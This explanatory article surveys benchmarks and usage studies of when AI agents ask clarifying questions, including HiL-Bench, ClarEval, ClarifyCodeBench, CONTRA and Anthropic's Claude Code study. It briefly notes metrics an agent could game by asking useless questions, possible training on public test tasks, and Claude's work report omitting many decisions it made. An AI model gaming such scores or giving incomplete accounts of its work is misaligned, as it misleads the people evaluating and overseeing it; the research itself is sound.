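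When Gemini had no ask tool, it also tended to explore the database without running the query it needed. With the tool, it more often ran a query but got the details wrong. Its questions were often too broad for the simulated user to answer.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that each family of models fails in its own way across different kinds of task. The database results fit this better than the software results, so the kind of task seems to matter as well as the model. On software tasks, the models failed in much more similar ways, and Trinh and colleagues found no case in which Claude stated that a task was impossible.

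### Newer models

Newer models have superseded all four, and the best of them do far better. In early December 2026, the leaderboard run by Scale AI, Trinh and colleagues' company, listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and Grok 4.7 at 76.0%, with overlapping margins of error of 4 to 5 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0%, and GPT-5.3-Codex came last with 4.3%. These scores appear to be success rates across both kinds of task.

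Some leaderboard scores differ from those in the original paper. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has 38.3% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper, so newer scores should be compared only with other leaderboard scores. The best models on the leaderboard still succeed about twice as often as Opus 4.6.

Later models didn't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, slightly below Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below GPT-5.5's 39.7%. The ranking doesn't include how many questions each model asked, so a model could have risen by asking more often instead of more selectively. It could also have risen because its developer trained on the 200 public tasks. Scores on the 100 private tasks alone would help rule this out.

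### Tests for coding agents

Several other tests measure how quickly an agent asks the right questions. For ClarEval, from March 2026, Li, Wu and Chang made 2,250 incomplete instructions from 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. They record the turn in which the agent recovers each missing requirement and average over those it recovers. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements and took 1.5 turns on average, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4.

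This average counts only the requirements the agent recovers. An agent that recovers one of four in its first turn and then stops gets a perfect average of 1. An agent that recovers all four, one per turn, gets 2.5, which looks worse.

ClarifyCodeBench, from July 2026, has a similar problem. Its 419 incomplete tasks each have one to three gaps, and its main score gives a good question more credit the earlier the agent asks it. A relevant question is worth 1 if it comes first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third. The benchmark divides the agent's total by the highest total possible for the number of questions it asked, counting no more questions than there are gaps. On a task with two gaps, an agent that asks a good question, a useless one and another good one scores 1.5 ÷ 1.63, or 0.92. An agent that stops after the first good question scores 1, although it has missed one of the two gaps.

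Fang and colleagues therefore add a second score for asking roughly the right number of questions. But an agent could score well on it by asking the right number of useless questions, so both scores need to be read alongside recall.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested a method for choosing questions on the same tasks and 80 complete ones. The method generates many candidate questions. For each question, it generates two plausible answers, writes three programs per answer, and runs all six programs on the same inputs. It drops the question if the two answers don't lead to reliably different outputs. This is a practical way to check whether an answer would change anything, and it requires no training.

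The table shows the results with GPT-5.5. Ask-or-Assume has a second agent review whether to ask, and ClarifyGPT asks when several programs written from the same request behave differently.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 59.3% | 15.1% | 24.1% | 62.5% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 34.3% | 20.3% | 25.5% | 63.7% |
| ClarifyGPT | 20.0% | 28.5% | 23.5% | 64.0% |
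| CONTRA | 50.2% | 36.7% | 42.4% | 64.6% |

CONTRA found more than twice as many gaps as the ordinary prompt, but its programs passed only about two percentage points more often, possibly because GPT-5.5 could often guess the missing facts, such as a usual output format. A question that matches a gap on the developer's list is worth very little if the agent would have guessed right. Running the agent on the incomplete version without a user would show how often it guesses right. HiL-Bench's tasks, by contrast, were chosen so that guessing almost never works.

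The program that runs the model also affects how often it asks questions. Fang and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B in two coding tools, Claude Code and OpenHands. On tasks with no missing information, the model asked needless questions 5% of the time with Claude Code and 32.5% with OpenHands. When tasks did have gaps, it found few of them with either tool (6.3% and 8.4%, respectively). Developers should therefore test an agent in the program its users will use.

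The simulated user can distort these tests too. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so every attempt failed. The agent passed when it was given the original request and asked no question. Across the benchmark, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Before concluding that questions harm an agent's results, a developer should check whether the answers it received were right.

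### Claude Code in ordinary use

Once an agent is in use, its developer can also measure how often it asks real users for clarification. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) examined 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. At every level of complexity, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

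Anthropic used Claude to group the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 turns:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third group consists entirely of clarifying questions. Offering a choice between approaches also counts if Claude needs to know the user's preference, but it is closer to a confirmation request if Claude has already chosen one and offers the others as a courtesy. Depending on how many of these choices count, clarifying questions made up between 13% and 48% of the stops, before counting any requests for test results.

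Anthropic takes the increase in questions on more complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before making changes, may affect how often it stops. Anthropic couldn't read the sessions for privacy reasons, so it relied on Claude's classifications of them.

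The increase is also hard to interpret because complex tasks involve more decisions. Suppose a simple task has one decision that the user should make and a complex task has five. An agent that asks one question in half of the simple tasks and one in every complex task has twice the ask rate on complex tasks, but it raises only 20% of the user's decisions there, compared with 50% on simple tasks.

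Baumann and colleagues found a different pattern in independent data. In their sessions from public software projects, users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked them questions. Baumann and colleagues call the gap between its ask rate and Anthropic's figures surprising. The two studies cover different people, projects and months, and may also count questions differently. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and a count based on that tool would miss questions Claude writes as ordinary text.

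### The questions that nobody asked

Usage logs can give a rough estimate of precision if a person reads each question and its answer and judges whether the answer changed what the agent did. The same method can't estimate recall, because recall requires the total number of gaps, and the log records only the ones that somebody mentioned.

Suppose an agent deletes duplicate customer records, using email addresses to identify them, without asking the user which field to use. If the user wanted email addresses, the log looks the same as one from a task with complete instructions. If the user wanted account numbers and notices the mistake, the log contains a correction, but it may look the same as one from a user who changed their mind. If the user never notices the mistake, the log shows a successful task.

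The logs may leave out some of the worst failures. Baumann and colleagues include a session only if the user saved some of the resulting work, so their data can miss sessions that users gave up on. The recorded sessions have an average success rating of 73 out of 100. If a fifth of all sessions were missing and each deserved a zero, the true average would be about 58.

A developer can look for missed questions by reviewing the decisions an agent made without consulting anyone. Fang and colleagues built a version of CONTRA that lists these decisions after Claude Code finishes a job. On 40 small changes to real Python projects, it listed 262 decisions, 116 of which didn't appear in Claude's own report of its work. Many of these probably weren't worth a question. The developer could show the list to the user and ask which decisions they would have wanted to make themselves.

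A small experiment would provide stronger evidence. In a random 5% of sessions, with the users' consent, the agent would record its planned action at its most uncertain decision, then ask the user even if it would normally have gone ahead. Suppose the answer contradicts the plan in 20 of 100 cases where the agent would normally have gone ahead. If a right result scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and each question subtracts 0.1, asking in those cases adds an average of 0.2 and subtracts only 0.1, so the agent has been asking too little. If only three answers contradict the plan, asking adds an average of just 0.03, so the agent was right not to ask.
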